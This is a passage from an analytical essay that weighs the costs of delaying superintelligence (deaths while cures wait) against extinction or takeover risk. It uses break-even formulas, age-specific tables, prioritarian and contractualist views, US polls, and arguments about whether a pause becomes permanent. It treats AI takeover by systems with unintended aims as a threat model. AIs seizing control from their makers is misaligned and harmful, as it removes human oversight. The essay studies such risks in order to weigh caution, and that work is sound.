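Barnett agrees that a takeover that killed everyone would be terrible for the people it killed. He also accepts that a utilitarian could argue for delay on other grounds, for example that AIs would not be conscious, but he complains that people rarely make those arguments explicitly.

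The weak premise is the third. Barnett thinks an AI civilisation might be far better or far worse than a human one, so our ignorance is symmetrical and we should suspend judgement. But a utilitarian still has to choose, and that requires estimating how valuable each future would be on average. Avoiding a takeover would still justify enormous delays if the AIs' future were worth 1 percent less than the human one on average, though a total utilitarian should hope for a takeover if it were worth 1 percent more.

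There is some reason to expect it to be worth less. People who stayed in control could also create happy digital minds, once they had learned whether such minds are conscious. A takeover would settle the matter before anyone knew. Humanity could wait and hand over power later, but it could not take power back. AIs that seized control would also have aims their makers did not intend, and those aims might not include anyone's happiness. (People have often ignored the happiness of others too, so this last reason is weaker.)

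One reader accepted Barnett's charge and said that human civilisation mattered more to them than one built by AIs that had killed everybody. Barnett is right that this is not an impartial utilitarian view, but people don't have to be utilitarians to favour a slowdown.

His argument, if it succeeds, removes one reason for delay but does not show that faster is better. The interests of people alive now remain, and they could favor either speed or delay.

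### His second argument: the far future is too uncertain

1. The less reliably we can predict an effect, the less weight we should give it.
2. Nobody can predict how slowing AI would change the next billion years. Experts still disagree about what a housing policy will do in the next twenty or thirty.
3. We can predict much more reliably that a delay would cost people medicine and income over the next few decades.
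4. So the effects on people alive now should decide.

Barnett adds that a slowdown might only postpone a world run by AIs. Its supporters would have to show that it changes something permanently.

MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond existential risk* that lasting changes are possible because values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in. If so, decisions made in the next few years might still matter in the year 3000. This argument counters the claim that long-run effects always fade, but it does not show that delaying AI by a year would lock in better values. A slowdown could also give a bad government time to catch up.

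The second and third premises also exaggerate the contrast between the two kinds of effect. The estimated toll of a year's delay ranges from about 300,000 to 56 million deaths, depending on two guesses about medicine. The cures and the catastrophe are both forecasts about machines that nobody has built. Barnett himself points out that nearly every story about AI killing everyone assumes extremely capable AI, which could also do enormous good. Anyone who takes either the cures or extinction seriously should therefore take the other seriously too.

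### His third argument: future people would swamp the living

1. If every possible person counts, more than 10²³ lives are at stake.
2. Next to that number, the eight billion people alive now make almost no difference to any decision.
3. A moral view on which living people barely matter is unacceptable.
4. So we should not give each possible person significant weight.

A utilitarian can correctly reply that each living person still counts as much as anyone else and that future people merely outnumber them, but this would not comfort a patient whose cure comes too late.

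Some advocates of much greater caution share Barnett's worry. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley say that the argument from future generations "overshoots". Taken literally, it could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents never leave, in case they have to rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley add that very cautious regulation of technology might deprive people of cures.

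But people can reject that extreme and still give future generations some weight. *The Time-Relative Account of Interests* defends the view that we have both impersonal reasons and reasons to benefit particular people, and that the second kind are sometimes stronger.

A simple formula shows what a compromise would mean for AI. Let *F* be the total weight of all future generations, as a multiple of what people alive now have at stake. Extinction would then be 1 + *F* times as bad as it is for the living alone, while most of the loss from a short delay would still fall on the living. The break-even risk reduction is therefore about

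*b*/(1 + *F*),

where *b* is the reduction needed if only the living count. With a 20 percent risk, *b* is about 0.5 percentage points for a year's delay. If the whole future counts for as much as everyone alive today, the figure falls to 0.25 points, and if it counts for nine times as much, it falls to 0.05. None of these weights turns living people into a rounding error.

### Why counting only the living need not favour speed

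Extinction would kill everyone alive, including the patients waiting for a cure. A presentist who expects great things from AI therefore has to ask how large the risk is and how quickly waiting would reduce it. The table shows how much of the risk a year's delay would have to remove to be worthwhile for people alive now. It uses real death rates and assumes that success would give survivors 1,400 years of life:

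| Risk of launching today | Share of that risk a year's delay must remove |
|---|---|
| 1% | 67% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 15% | 4% |
| 20% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 0.6% |

At a 1 percent risk, a delay makes sense only if a single year's work removes two-thirds of the risk, while at 50 percent almost any progress is enough. The required reductions would be smaller if AI cured diseases but did not stop ageing.

Barnett suggests that, from a personal point of view, acceleration is the more practical choice for people who put the risk of extinction below about 15 percent. At 15 percent, the table supports him only if a year of safety work removes less than 4 percent of the risk. If each year of work removes 10 percent, people alive now should wait about seven years.

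He says he would accept a one-year delay that lowered extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. Both judgements are right given the table's assumptions. If the risk is 20 percent, a one-year delay must lower it by about half a percentage point to be worthwhile, and a ten-year delay by about six.

So his case rests mainly on two factual beliefs, that the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. To support the second, he points out that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. These examples are good evidence about technologies whose failures leave survivors to learn from them. They also count more heavily against a long halt than against pacing, under which people would keep using AI and finding its faults.

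In his calculations, Bostrom treats death as the worst outcome. A commenter on his paper objected that AI could instead leave large numbers of people in servitude they could never escape. Many of them would be people alive today, so this outcome matters on every person-affecting view. If 1,400 years of misery would be as bad as 1,400 good years would be good, a 1 percent chance of that misery should weigh about as much as a 2 percent chance of death.

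Another way to live longer would also weaken the case for hurrying. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years, even without AGI. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then expose them to no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimated how likely this was. Bostrom pointed to his reply to someone else, in which he gave no figures but noted that progress in longevity medicine has been slow and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

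### Catastrophe spending that pays for itself

Shulman and Thornley show that concern for living people is enough to make catastrophic risk a serious problem, without appeal to future generations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates of the dangers from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the risk at about 17 percent over a century, or 1.85 percent over a decade. That gives an American about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

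Shulman and Thornley propose measures including vaccine research, nuclear agreements and AI safety research, at a cost of less than $400 billion over the decade. They assume these would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the low end of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so their share of the benefit is about $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

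The 0.1-point figure is the least certain. Shulman and Thornley defend it as a conservative estimate and think 0.5 points is more likely, but nobody can measure it.

Their proposals cost money, but a slowdown would also cause deaths. A similar test for a slowdown would compare the deaths it caused with the deaths it could be expected to prevent. If a year's delay caused 15.5 million deaths, as in the middle case, it would have to lower the chance of everyone dying by about 0.2 percentage points to break even. If it caused 62 million, it would have to lower that chance by about 0.75 points. Counting years of life instead of deaths would make the delay look better if AI brought only ordinary cures, because the people who died waiting would mostly be old.

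*Is the far future irrelevant for moral decision-making?* summarises a more general argument by Lundgren and Kudlek (2024). They argue that people can see that preventing extinction is urgent without thinking about the distant future, just as they could see that slavery should end. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* replies that concern for future people may be needed to justify putting extinction ahead of other causes, such as global health. Both can be right, because concern for the living can justify spending far more on preventing extinction without making it the best use of every dollar.

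### People who might live for centuries

Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that the far future may matter even on person-affecting views, because some people alive today might live to see it. If a treatment stopped ageing and left a yearly risk of death of 0.13 percent, the rate for Americans aged 30, people would live about 770 years on average. Gustafsson and Kosonen calculate that someone with more than an 8 percent chance of getting such a treatment has more expected years of life after the next century than during it.

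Gustafsson and Kosonen also make a stronger version of their claim, that the far future matters overwhelmingly to some people alive now. They define "overwhelmingly" as at least 10,000 times as many years of life. Stopping ageing would not be enough, because accidents would still kill people, so they rely on uploading, in which a computer simulates a person's brain and could run many copies. Their argument assumes that the copies would be conscious and that each copy's well-being would count as the original person's own. They defend these assumptions but admit that few people would be certain of all of them. The weaker claim needs only the treatment for ageing.

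Someone with so much to gain should want humanity to avoid extinction, but they should also want life extension to arrive before they die, and these aims conflict. Gustafsson and Kosonen conclude that people who care about the far future because of what they stand to gain should accept more risk from AI than other longtermists would.

Longer lives after a successful launch only slightly increase the risk reduction needed to justify a delay, because they make surviving the launch more valuable as well as surviving the wait. Even if success meant living forever, about 0.75 percent of people would die during a year's delay, and only 80 percent of them would have survived a launch with a 20 percent risk. The delay would therefore have to lower the risk by 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile for an average person, compared with 0.5 when success means living 1,400 years.

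### Claims that people don't add up

The calculations so far add up gains and losses across people. *Contractualists*, such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, instead ask whether any individual could reasonably reject the principle behind a policy. They usually compare objections one person at a time, so minor complaints cannot outweigh a serious one, however many people have them. A related principle of Parfit's, which Gustafsson and Kosonen discuss, favours the outcome in which the largest loss to any one person is as small as possible.

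Suppose launching advanced AI today has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, another year's work would cut that to 18 percent, and success gives survivors 1,400 more years of life. A man with a month to live can expect 1,120 years from a launch today (80 percent of 1,400) and almost nothing from a launch next year. A healthy woman of 25 can expect to gain about 28 years from the delay (2 percent of 1,400). His complaint against waiting is therefore about 40 times as strong as her complaint against launching today.

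If only the strongest complaint matters, AI should be launched today, even if only one person were dying and eight billion others would be safer waiting. The same rule has implications that few people would accept. It would forbid waiting even a day for one more safety check, because someone dies every day, and it would condemn drug trials that make dying patients wait.

The result changes if complaints depend on what actually happens to people instead of on their chances beforehand. If a launch today would kill everyone but a launch next year would succeed, the woman loses as much from hurrying as the man would lose from waiting if today's launch were safe, so the strongest complaints on the two sides are about equal. We might break the tie by multiplying the number of people affected on each side by the probability. The delay has a 2 percent chance of saving 8.3 billion people, or 166 million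 on average, and an 80 percent chance of depriving 62 million people of their cure, or about 50 million on average. This favours the delay, but it relies on adding up losses across people, which comparing individual complaints was meant to avoid.

Many people also feel a stronger duty to an *identified victim*, someone they can point to, than to a *statistical victim*, an unknown member of a large group. This seems to favour speed, since doctors know who is dying on the fibrosis ward, while a slightly safer launch improves everyone's chances. But most people who would die during a year's delay are statistical victims too. Nobody knows in January which apparently healthy people will have a fatal heart attack in August. And although we can't know whether AI will kill everyone, we could already name the people it would kill, including the patients on the ward.

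Refusing to add up small losses can also make a delay look better. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, the 75 who died lost 1,500 QALYs, and the survivors' small losses came to about 990. If small losses cannot combine to outweigh someone's life, only the 1,500 counts. To be worthwhile, the delay then has to lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.25 percentage points instead of 0.4.

Ignoring the survivors' year of waiting because it is minor for each of them works only if a small chance of death is not also a minor loss. Cutting the risk by 0.25 percentage points improves each person's chance of surviving by only 1 in 400. A plausible reason to treat the two differently is that a small risk can still end in a death, whereas nobody who survives the year loses more than a tenth of a QALY by waiting.

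### A 97 percent chance of death and the death of 97 percent

In Bostrom's simplest model, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy even if it has nearly a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Bostrom adds in a footnote that this probability could also represent the expected fraction of humanity that dies. One reader used the footnote to attack the whole approach.

Suppose someone offered to kill 97 percent of people for certain and give everyone else 1,400 years of life. That averages 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 they expect now, so the deal comes out ahead in the model. Almost everyone would find it monstrous. The gamble on superintelligence looks even worse to anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the deal leaves about 250 million survivors who could have children and rebuild, while the gamble will probably leave nobody.

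The objection does not depend on the figure of 97 percent. The reader found that with an initial risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 5 percent a year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's basic model comes when the risk is still 32 percent. The matching deal would kill almost a third of humanity. With real death rates, the best wait under the same settings is about 21 years, until the risk is about 17 percent. The matching deal would then kill about a sixth of humanity, which hardly answers the objection.

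Bostrom denied that he had called a 97 percent risk acceptable. He also wrote that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the outcomes score the same. He added that a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal results, which some egalitarians would object to.

The first reply is partly convincing. Whoever carried out the deal would be killing people deliberately, while a developer who launches a risky system hopes that nobody dies. But the developer still imposes the risk on everyone. The second reply oddly implies that everyone dying would be better in one respect than a few people surviving. The objection therefore shows that average life expectancy leaves out two important things, how people die and whether anyone survives them. It does not show that every risk to everyone's life is as bad as murder, since people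 accept some risk to themselves and their neighbours when they allow cars on the road.

### Bostrom's defence of his narrow scope

Other readers objected to the person-affecting assumption itself. One compared it to advising someone who wants to avoid death and doesn't care whom they kill. Another thought the problem was combining it with a crude measure of well-being. People alive now want their children to flourish and the world to go on, so extinction would end their lives and defeat many of their wishes. A presentist who counts those wishes has an extra reason for caution.

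Bostrom said in his defence that he was only working out what one moral perspective implies, as he had done for the impersonal perspective in earlier papers. He also argued that governments act more as if they care about their present citizens than as if they count every possible future person equally. His critics replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out.

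The subtitle of Bostrom's paper says that it concerns existing people, and taking one perspective at a time is a reasonable way to study a hard question. But some of the paper's conclusions read like general advice. For example, it calls risky surgery "the appropriate analogy" for superintelligence without adding that the analogy holds only if future generations don't count.

Bostrom suggests treating the person-affecting view as one group in a *moral parliament*, an imaginary assembly in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to how plausible it seems. Suppose this parliament had to decide when to launch a system with a 20 percent risk, and safety work removed 10 percent of the remaining risk every year. The person-affecting delegates, who count only people alive now, would want to wait about 9.5 years. Total utilitarian delegates, if they ignored every other danger to humanity,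 would want to wait about 160 years. Both groups would vote for the extra year or two that Amodei wants. If safety work removed only 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, the person-affecting delegates would vote to launch today, and the total utilitarians would vote to wait more than 1,400 years.

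## How the interests of living people differ, and what they say they want

A launch date that suits a student may be too late for her grandfather, but the calculations so far have mostly treated people alive now as one group with an average risk of death.

### Break-even figures by age

A healthy woman of 20, a woman of 50, and a man of 80 with heart disease face different risks of dying in the next year. In rich countries, that risk is about 0.07 percent for a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.4 percent at 50 and 5 percent at 80. Heart disease ranges from mild to rapidly fatal, but if the man's doubles his risk, he has a 10 percent chance of dying within the year.

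Let *d* now be one person's own chance of dying during a one-year delay. With a launch risk of *p* and, as before, *L* = 1,400 years, the delay is in that person's interest if it lowers the risk by at least

(*d*(1 − *p*) − 1/*L*)/(1 − *d*).

This is the earlier population-wide rule divided by 1 − *d*. The division makes almost no difference for the young, but it matters for the man of 80, because a safer launch helps him only if he lives to see it.

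The last column of the table gives each person's best wait if the risk starts at 20 percent and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year:

| Person | Yearly risk of death | Break-even fall, 20% launch risk | Break-even fall, 50% launch risk | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, aged 20 | 0.07% | None needed | None needed | About 24 years |
| Aged 50 | 0.4% | 0.25 points | 0.13 points | About 9.5 years |
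| Aged 80, average health | 5% | 4.1 points | 2.6 points | None |
| Aged 80, heart disease | 10% | 8.8 points | 5.5 points | None |

The 20-year-old gains from a delay even if researchers achieve nothing during it. She already has the low death rate that a successful launch would give her, so she loses almost nothing by waiting, and she gets another year of life before facing the danger. But she will need the treatment when she is older, so she shouldn't wait forever.

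For the man with heart disease, waiting a year is worthwhile only if safety work in that time removes almost half of a 20 percent launch risk. If the launch risk were only 5 percent, no safety work could make the wait worthwhile for him, because he is twice as likely to die during the year as in the launch. The same is true of anyone whose chance of dying within the year is clearly higher than the launch risk.

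The population-wide figure of about 0.5 points is a poor guide to what most individuals should want, because older people raise the average. About three in five people alive are under 40, and at rich-country death rates a 40-year-old needs a fall of only 0.06 points.

These differences shrink if AI cures diseases without stopping ageing. If a cure for heart disease gave the man nine more years on average, he would need a fall of only about 2 points. The 20-year-old and the 50-year-old would need none. Impatience also narrows the gap between young and old. If people discount later years by 3 percent a year and life after the launch is twice as good, the required falls are 0.9 points at 20, 1.2 at 50 and 10 for the man with heart disease.

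### Giving priority to the worse off

*Prioritarian weighting* gives a benefit more moral weight the worse off its recipient is. Bostrom argues that it favours launching superintelligence earlier, because people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose from the gamble and more to gain. The old and sick are also less able to wait for better odds.

Giving extra weight to even a few very sick people can greatly change how much a delay must reduce risk to be worthwhile. Suppose a town of 100 has 60 people like the woman of 20, 36 like the woman of 50, and four like the man with heart disease. If everyone counts equally, a year's delay has to cut a 20 percent risk by 0.4 percentage points. If the last four each count three times as much as everyone else, an arbitrary weight, it has to cut the risk by about 1 point.

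Poverty has a smaller effect unless it also shortens life. For a 50-year-old who discounts by 3 percent, the break-even figure rises from 1.2 to about 2.5 points if a successful launch would make life ten times better instead of twice as good. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries don't have more time to wait just because their populations are younger, since life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. The gap is smaller, but still exists, when measured by the years that people of all ages have left.

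His argument depends on poor people getting the treatments. He acknowledges that citizens of the country leading AI development might benefit more than others, but his paper doesn't examine this. That is a large omission for an argument about giving priority to the poor, given how slowly HIV drugs reached Africa.

If a farmer in a poor country has a steady 5 percent chance of dying each year, and a rejuvenation treatment reaches her country 15 years after launch, she has a 46 percent chance of living to see it. Launching a year sooner raises this to 49 percent. Cutting the lag from 15 years to five raises it to 77 percent, with no added danger to anyone. Someone who wants to give her priority should therefore work on shortening the lag before trying to bring the launch forward.

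If she can't get the treatment, the launch endangers her without benefiting her. She can expect to live about 20 more years as things are. If the treatment would add ten years, a launch with a 20 percent risk raises her life expectancy only if she has more than a 50 percent chance of getting the treatment. If it would add 1,400 years, a 0.5 percent chance is enough. The case for taking this risk on behalf of the poor therefore depends heavily on rejuvenation, and less on ordinary cures, even though it is easier to imagine ordinary cures reaching them.

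### Four ways to count a lifespan

Prioritarians also have to decide whether age itself makes someone better or worse off. Bostrom considers four answers:

| What makes someone better off | Who gets priority | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| More years left | The old | Earlier |
| More years already lived | The young | Later |
| A longer total life | In rich countries, people around 80 | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
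| A "full cup" of about seventy years | People who might die before seventy | Significantly later |

The third row needs some explanation. In rich countries, a child can expect decades of medical progress, and a centenarian has already outlived most people. People around 80 have neither advantage, so their total lifespans may be the shortest. In poor countries, high infant mortality lowers the expected lifespan of newborns, and the overall effect is unclear.

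Bostrom argues against counting years already lived by describing a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30. A single dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the drug, and this seems right.

He also rejects the "full cup" view that life beyond about seventy adds little. He suggests that people may believe this because old age now often brings illness, loneliness and pain, which rejuvenation would remove. Even now, old people seldom agree that they have lived long enough. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

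This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an old man's extra years are worth little to him. It does not refute the *fair innings* view, associated with the philosopher John Harris and the health economist Alan Williams, which Bostrom mentions in a footnote. That view is about fairness between people. Someone who dies at 20 misses years that an 80-year-old has already had, however much the 80-year-old would enjoy living longer. The example of the two young patients doesn't count against this view either, because both would die at 30 without the drug and so have equal claims.

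Bostrom points out that a fair innings would be longer if people normally lived to 500. Someone who died at 80 would then have missed 420 years, and someone who died at 20 would have missed 480, so their claims would be nearly equal. The fair innings view strongly favours the young only if today's lifespan is the standard.

By that standard, we count only the years by which people fall short of seventy. Suppose the 62 million people who die in a year fall short by 12 years on average, and a safe launch of AI would have saved them all. If the launch has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, delaying it by a year means those people lose about 600 million expected years. But if the launch would have killed everyone, the delay gives about 7.7 billion people under seventy one more year, an expected gain of around 1.5 billion years. So the delay is worthwhile even if it doesn't make the launch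 safer.

Prioritarians can also disagree about when to judge who is worse off. Bostrom ranks people by how their lives would go without AGI. A prioritarian could instead judge lives by how they turn out. If a launch failed, the worst-off people would then be the babies it killed, and their loss would get the most weight. Bostrom's ranking leaves out this reason for caution.

### Parents and grandchildren

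An old man might accept a later launch for his granddaughter's sake, and she might want an earlier one for his. Bostrom thinks such concerns add up to "roughly a wash".

Suppose the three people in the first comparison are a grandfather, his daughter and her daughter. If they each care only about themselves, the grandfather needs a fall of 8.8 points, his daughter needs 0.25 points and his granddaughter needs none. If they each care equally about all three, they all need the same fall, about 2.8 points. Their concern for each other changes what each of them wants but not the family's total interests, so Bostrom is right about this case.

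The concerns stop cancelling out if people care more about the young. If all three give the granddaughter's interests triple weight, the figure falls to 1.7 points. Many grandparents would probably do this. Bostrom sees another small shift towards delay if prioritarians give the old extra weight, because old people mostly care about people younger than themselves.

Care for people not yet born cannot cancel out in this way, because the unborn have no present wishes about their great-grandparents' health. Häggström, who cares about future generations himself, doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. That is his guess about public opinion, which a survey could test.

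### A patient who wants AI to slow down

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, learned at 20 that she carried a mutation that greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. One in four women with her mutation develops breast cancer by 40, and Pierson's mother got it at 45. Around the time she learned of the mutation, Pierson met Dario Amodei, then a cancer researcher, who became her mentor. She was 35 when she wrote *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, which The Atlantic published in June 2026, a few weeks after surgeons removed her ovaries.

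Pierson writes that she nevertheless hopes for delays. She doubts that AI will cure cancer soon, because patient data are limited and researchers cannot experiment freely on patients. She also thinks scientists have not yet made full use of the AI they already have.

Pierson would cheer for more powerful AI if curing cancer were its only effect, but she worries that institutions are not ready for the others. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the company first blocked most basic biology questions for fear of bioweapons, which made the model less useful for cancer research than weaker ones. The US government then barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down. According to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), Pierson would wait longer for medical gains if this gave society more time to deal with threats to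 jobs, equality, privacy, peace and people's sense of meaning.

She doesn't expect the cure soon, so by her own account she gives up little, and her essay is weak evidence about what patients would choose if they thought a cure was close. Her choice also fits her interests better than the title suggests. Even if the mutation raised her risk of death to 0.5 percent a year, a year's delay would benefit her if it lowered a 20 percent launch risk by about 0.3 percentage points.

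Launching AI immediately could be in the narrow interest of a patient with advanced cancer and a one in three chance of dying this year, even with a 20 percent launch risk, if it would cure him in time. Pierson can reasonably accept a longer wait for herself, but not on his behalf.

### What the polls asked

Most Americans say that AI is developing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults, taken on 24–28 September 2026, in which 64 percent said that AI in the US was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent said too quickly, as did 54 percent of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports similar results from February, with 63 percent saying too quickly and 2 percent too slowly.

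People who say AI is developing "too fast" may mean many different things. The poll report *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast, a new AP-NORC* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a 58-year-old truck driver who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks. About eight in ten adults in the September poll wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and a similar share wanted high priority for protecting workers. About half wanted high priority for promoting innovation.

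Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, comes closer to measuring how people weigh speed against safety. It found that 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9 percent opposed it. Asked what US companies should do, 30 percent chose stopping development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent chose slowing down. In all, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

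Earlier polls found similar views. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 people, which framed the choice around competition with China, about eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to rapid advancement. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, found that just under two-thirds of US adults backed an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, reports that voters of all ages want the most powerful AI built only if people can shut it down and control it.

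Age seems to have the opposite effect on people's stated views from the one in the break-even table. According to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say the use of AI was moving too quickly. Older voters may be thinking of their grandchildren, or they may not expect AI to make them young again. Bostrom warns that what people say they want need not match their narrow interests, partly because they disagree about the risks and benefits.

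None of these questions mentions a loss as specific as a cure. Someone who supports safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" may be picturing a delayed chatbot rather than a relative's death. A better question might be, "Would you accept a one-year delay to new treatments for cancer and heart disease if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone from 20 to 18 percent?" Pollsters could vary the numbers and ask separately about treatments for ageing. Until someone does, the polls are good evidence that Americans want more caution, but they provide little evidence of how many lives Americans would trade for it.

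### Whose consent counts

Häggström argues that nobody should build superintelligence without informed consent. He thinks requiring it from every person on Earth might be too much to ask, since that would amount to a ban, so he would settle for "a solid majority of the world's population". No developer has anything close to that. Over half of voters in the United States oppose companies building superintelligent AI, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), and even if all Americans consented, they are only about 4 percent of the world's population.

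Getting informed consent would be harder than counting votes, because voters would have to accept a risk whose size nobody knows. Forecasters' estimates range from a few percent to well over half.

Delay also imposes losses on people without their consent. The man with heart disease never agreed to wait, and a year's delay might deprive him of centuries of life. A doctor needs a patient's permission to operate but not to leave him alone, which suggests that delay needs less justification. But a government that enforces a slowdown does more than leave people alone, because it stops willing developers from helping willing patients. Drug regulators do the same when they make dying patients wait for a trial to finish.

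A dying man who takes an untested drug risks mainly his own life, but a developer who launches superintelligence for his sake makes everyone else share the risk, and the man cannot consent for them. People who survive a year's delay can also change their minds and launch, whereas nobody could reverse a launch that killed everyone. Launching therefore needs much wider consent than waiting does.

A vote would not remove every complaint. If people voted by narrow self-interest, the young could easily outvote the old and sick, who would lose most from a delay. If a majority voted to launch, they would put everyone who voted against it at risk. For a limited delay, the approval of elected governments seems enough, as it is for other safety laws that cause some deaths but prevent more. An agreement among a few AI companies would not meet that standard, because patients have no vote in it.

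## How a delay could become permanent, and how a loss could be avoided

A government that approves a limited delay has to trust its successors to end it. If no successor ever ended it, the benefits of advanced AI would be lost permanently. But some people who would otherwise die during a delay might survive it if medicine improved without frontier AI or if cryonics worked.

### How much risk of permanence is worth taking

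Let *p* be the risk that launching superintelligence today kills everyone, *b* the amount by which a pause lowers that risk, and *h* the chance that the pause never ends. The expected loss from permanence is *h* times the whole future benefit. If a permanent ban were as bad as extinction, the pause would be worthwhile only if

(1 − *h*)(1 − *p* + *b*) > 1 − *p*, or *h* < *b*/(1 − *p* + *b*).

If the risk is 20 percent, a pause that lowers it to 18 percent is worthwhile only if the chance of the pause becoming permanent is below 2.4 percent.

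A ban is less bad than extinction, since people live out their ordinary lives. How much less depends on what AI would have done. If it would have given people 1,400 years, a ban takes away 1,360 of them. If it would have given them 60 years instead of 40, extinction takes 60 and a ban only 20. The table uses the 1,400-year case for people alive now, and includes deaths during the pause:

| Risk of launching today | Length of pause | Risk afterwards | Highest acceptable chance that the pause never ends |
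|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 years | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 1 year | 18% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 2 years | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 1 year | 45% | 9% |
| 50% | 2 years | 25% | 34% |

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). Someone who puts the risk of launching today that high could accept a one in three chance of a permanent ban in return for halving the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent could accept little more than a 1 percent chance of a ban for the same halving.

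For people who count future generations, the highest acceptable *h* depends on how good the future would be without superintelligence. If that future would be worth half as much as one with superintelligence, the highest acceptable *h* in the one-year, 20 percent case is about 6 percent. If human scientists would eventually achieve nearly everything superintelligence could, a permanent ban would be better than a launch with a 20 percent risk.

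A pause can have almost no chance of being permanent and still be a disaster for many of the people alive when it begins. If a pause had a 5 percent chance of ending each year, the chance that it would still be in force after a century would be only 0.6 percent, so humanity would almost certainly get the benefits. But roughly a fifth of the people alive when it began would die before it ended.

### A temporary ban that hardens

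*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is a considerable chance society will in practice impose an indefinite ban, even if it doesn't intend to. The essay cites as precedents the bans on human cloning and heritable gene editing, which may never end.

Bostrom also worries that a moratorium that begins as a short break for safety work could become permanent. He thinks the danger depends on who stops and why. If a leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it results from a mass movement that makes it shameful even to discuss superintelligence. A tightly enforced worldwide ban is most likely to become permanent, because it stops development in every country.

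Unfortunately, the features that make a ban effective also make it likely to last. A company that is three months ahead can pause for only three months without losing its lead.

Restarting AI development would also be harder to organise than stopping it. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. An international body that gave approvals would need to evaluate the systems, which may be difficult without sharing algorithms and other secrets between countries that distrust each other. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself in the paper, still thinks there is a strong case for building the ability to stop.

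Some recent proposals for pausing AI development include conditions for resuming it. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which a single company moves staff to alignment and product work, then resumes training if nobody follows. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, negotiate with China, and resume as slowly as the competition allows if the talks fail. The AI Futures Project, which published Lifland's reply, has also proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, roughly 9 percent of people alive today would die during the ten-year delay.

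An exit condition makes a permanent ban less likely, but politicians can rewrite the condition or move the date. Irving's version is the safest from such changes because the company needs nobody's permission to restart. Lifland's plan has an exit if the talks fail, but if they succeed, the resulting agreement will need its own exit condition.

A ban might also end because nobody can enforce it any longer. Carlsmith points out that research on algorithms is much harder to monitor than large collections of chips, and that better algorithms make any chips outside the agreement more powerful. So a ban meant to last forever might end suddenly, with whoever had cheated in control of the most capable system, which would be worse than an orderly restart.

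### Decision-makers who always prefer to wait

A permanent ban could happen even if nobody wants one. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to getting into cold water. A swimmer who has decided to go in stops at the edge and thinks "not yet". Ordinary discounting would explain this only if the swimmer discounted the future by about 50 percent a minute. Leaders might likewise approve a launch ten years away, then postpone it whenever the date came close.

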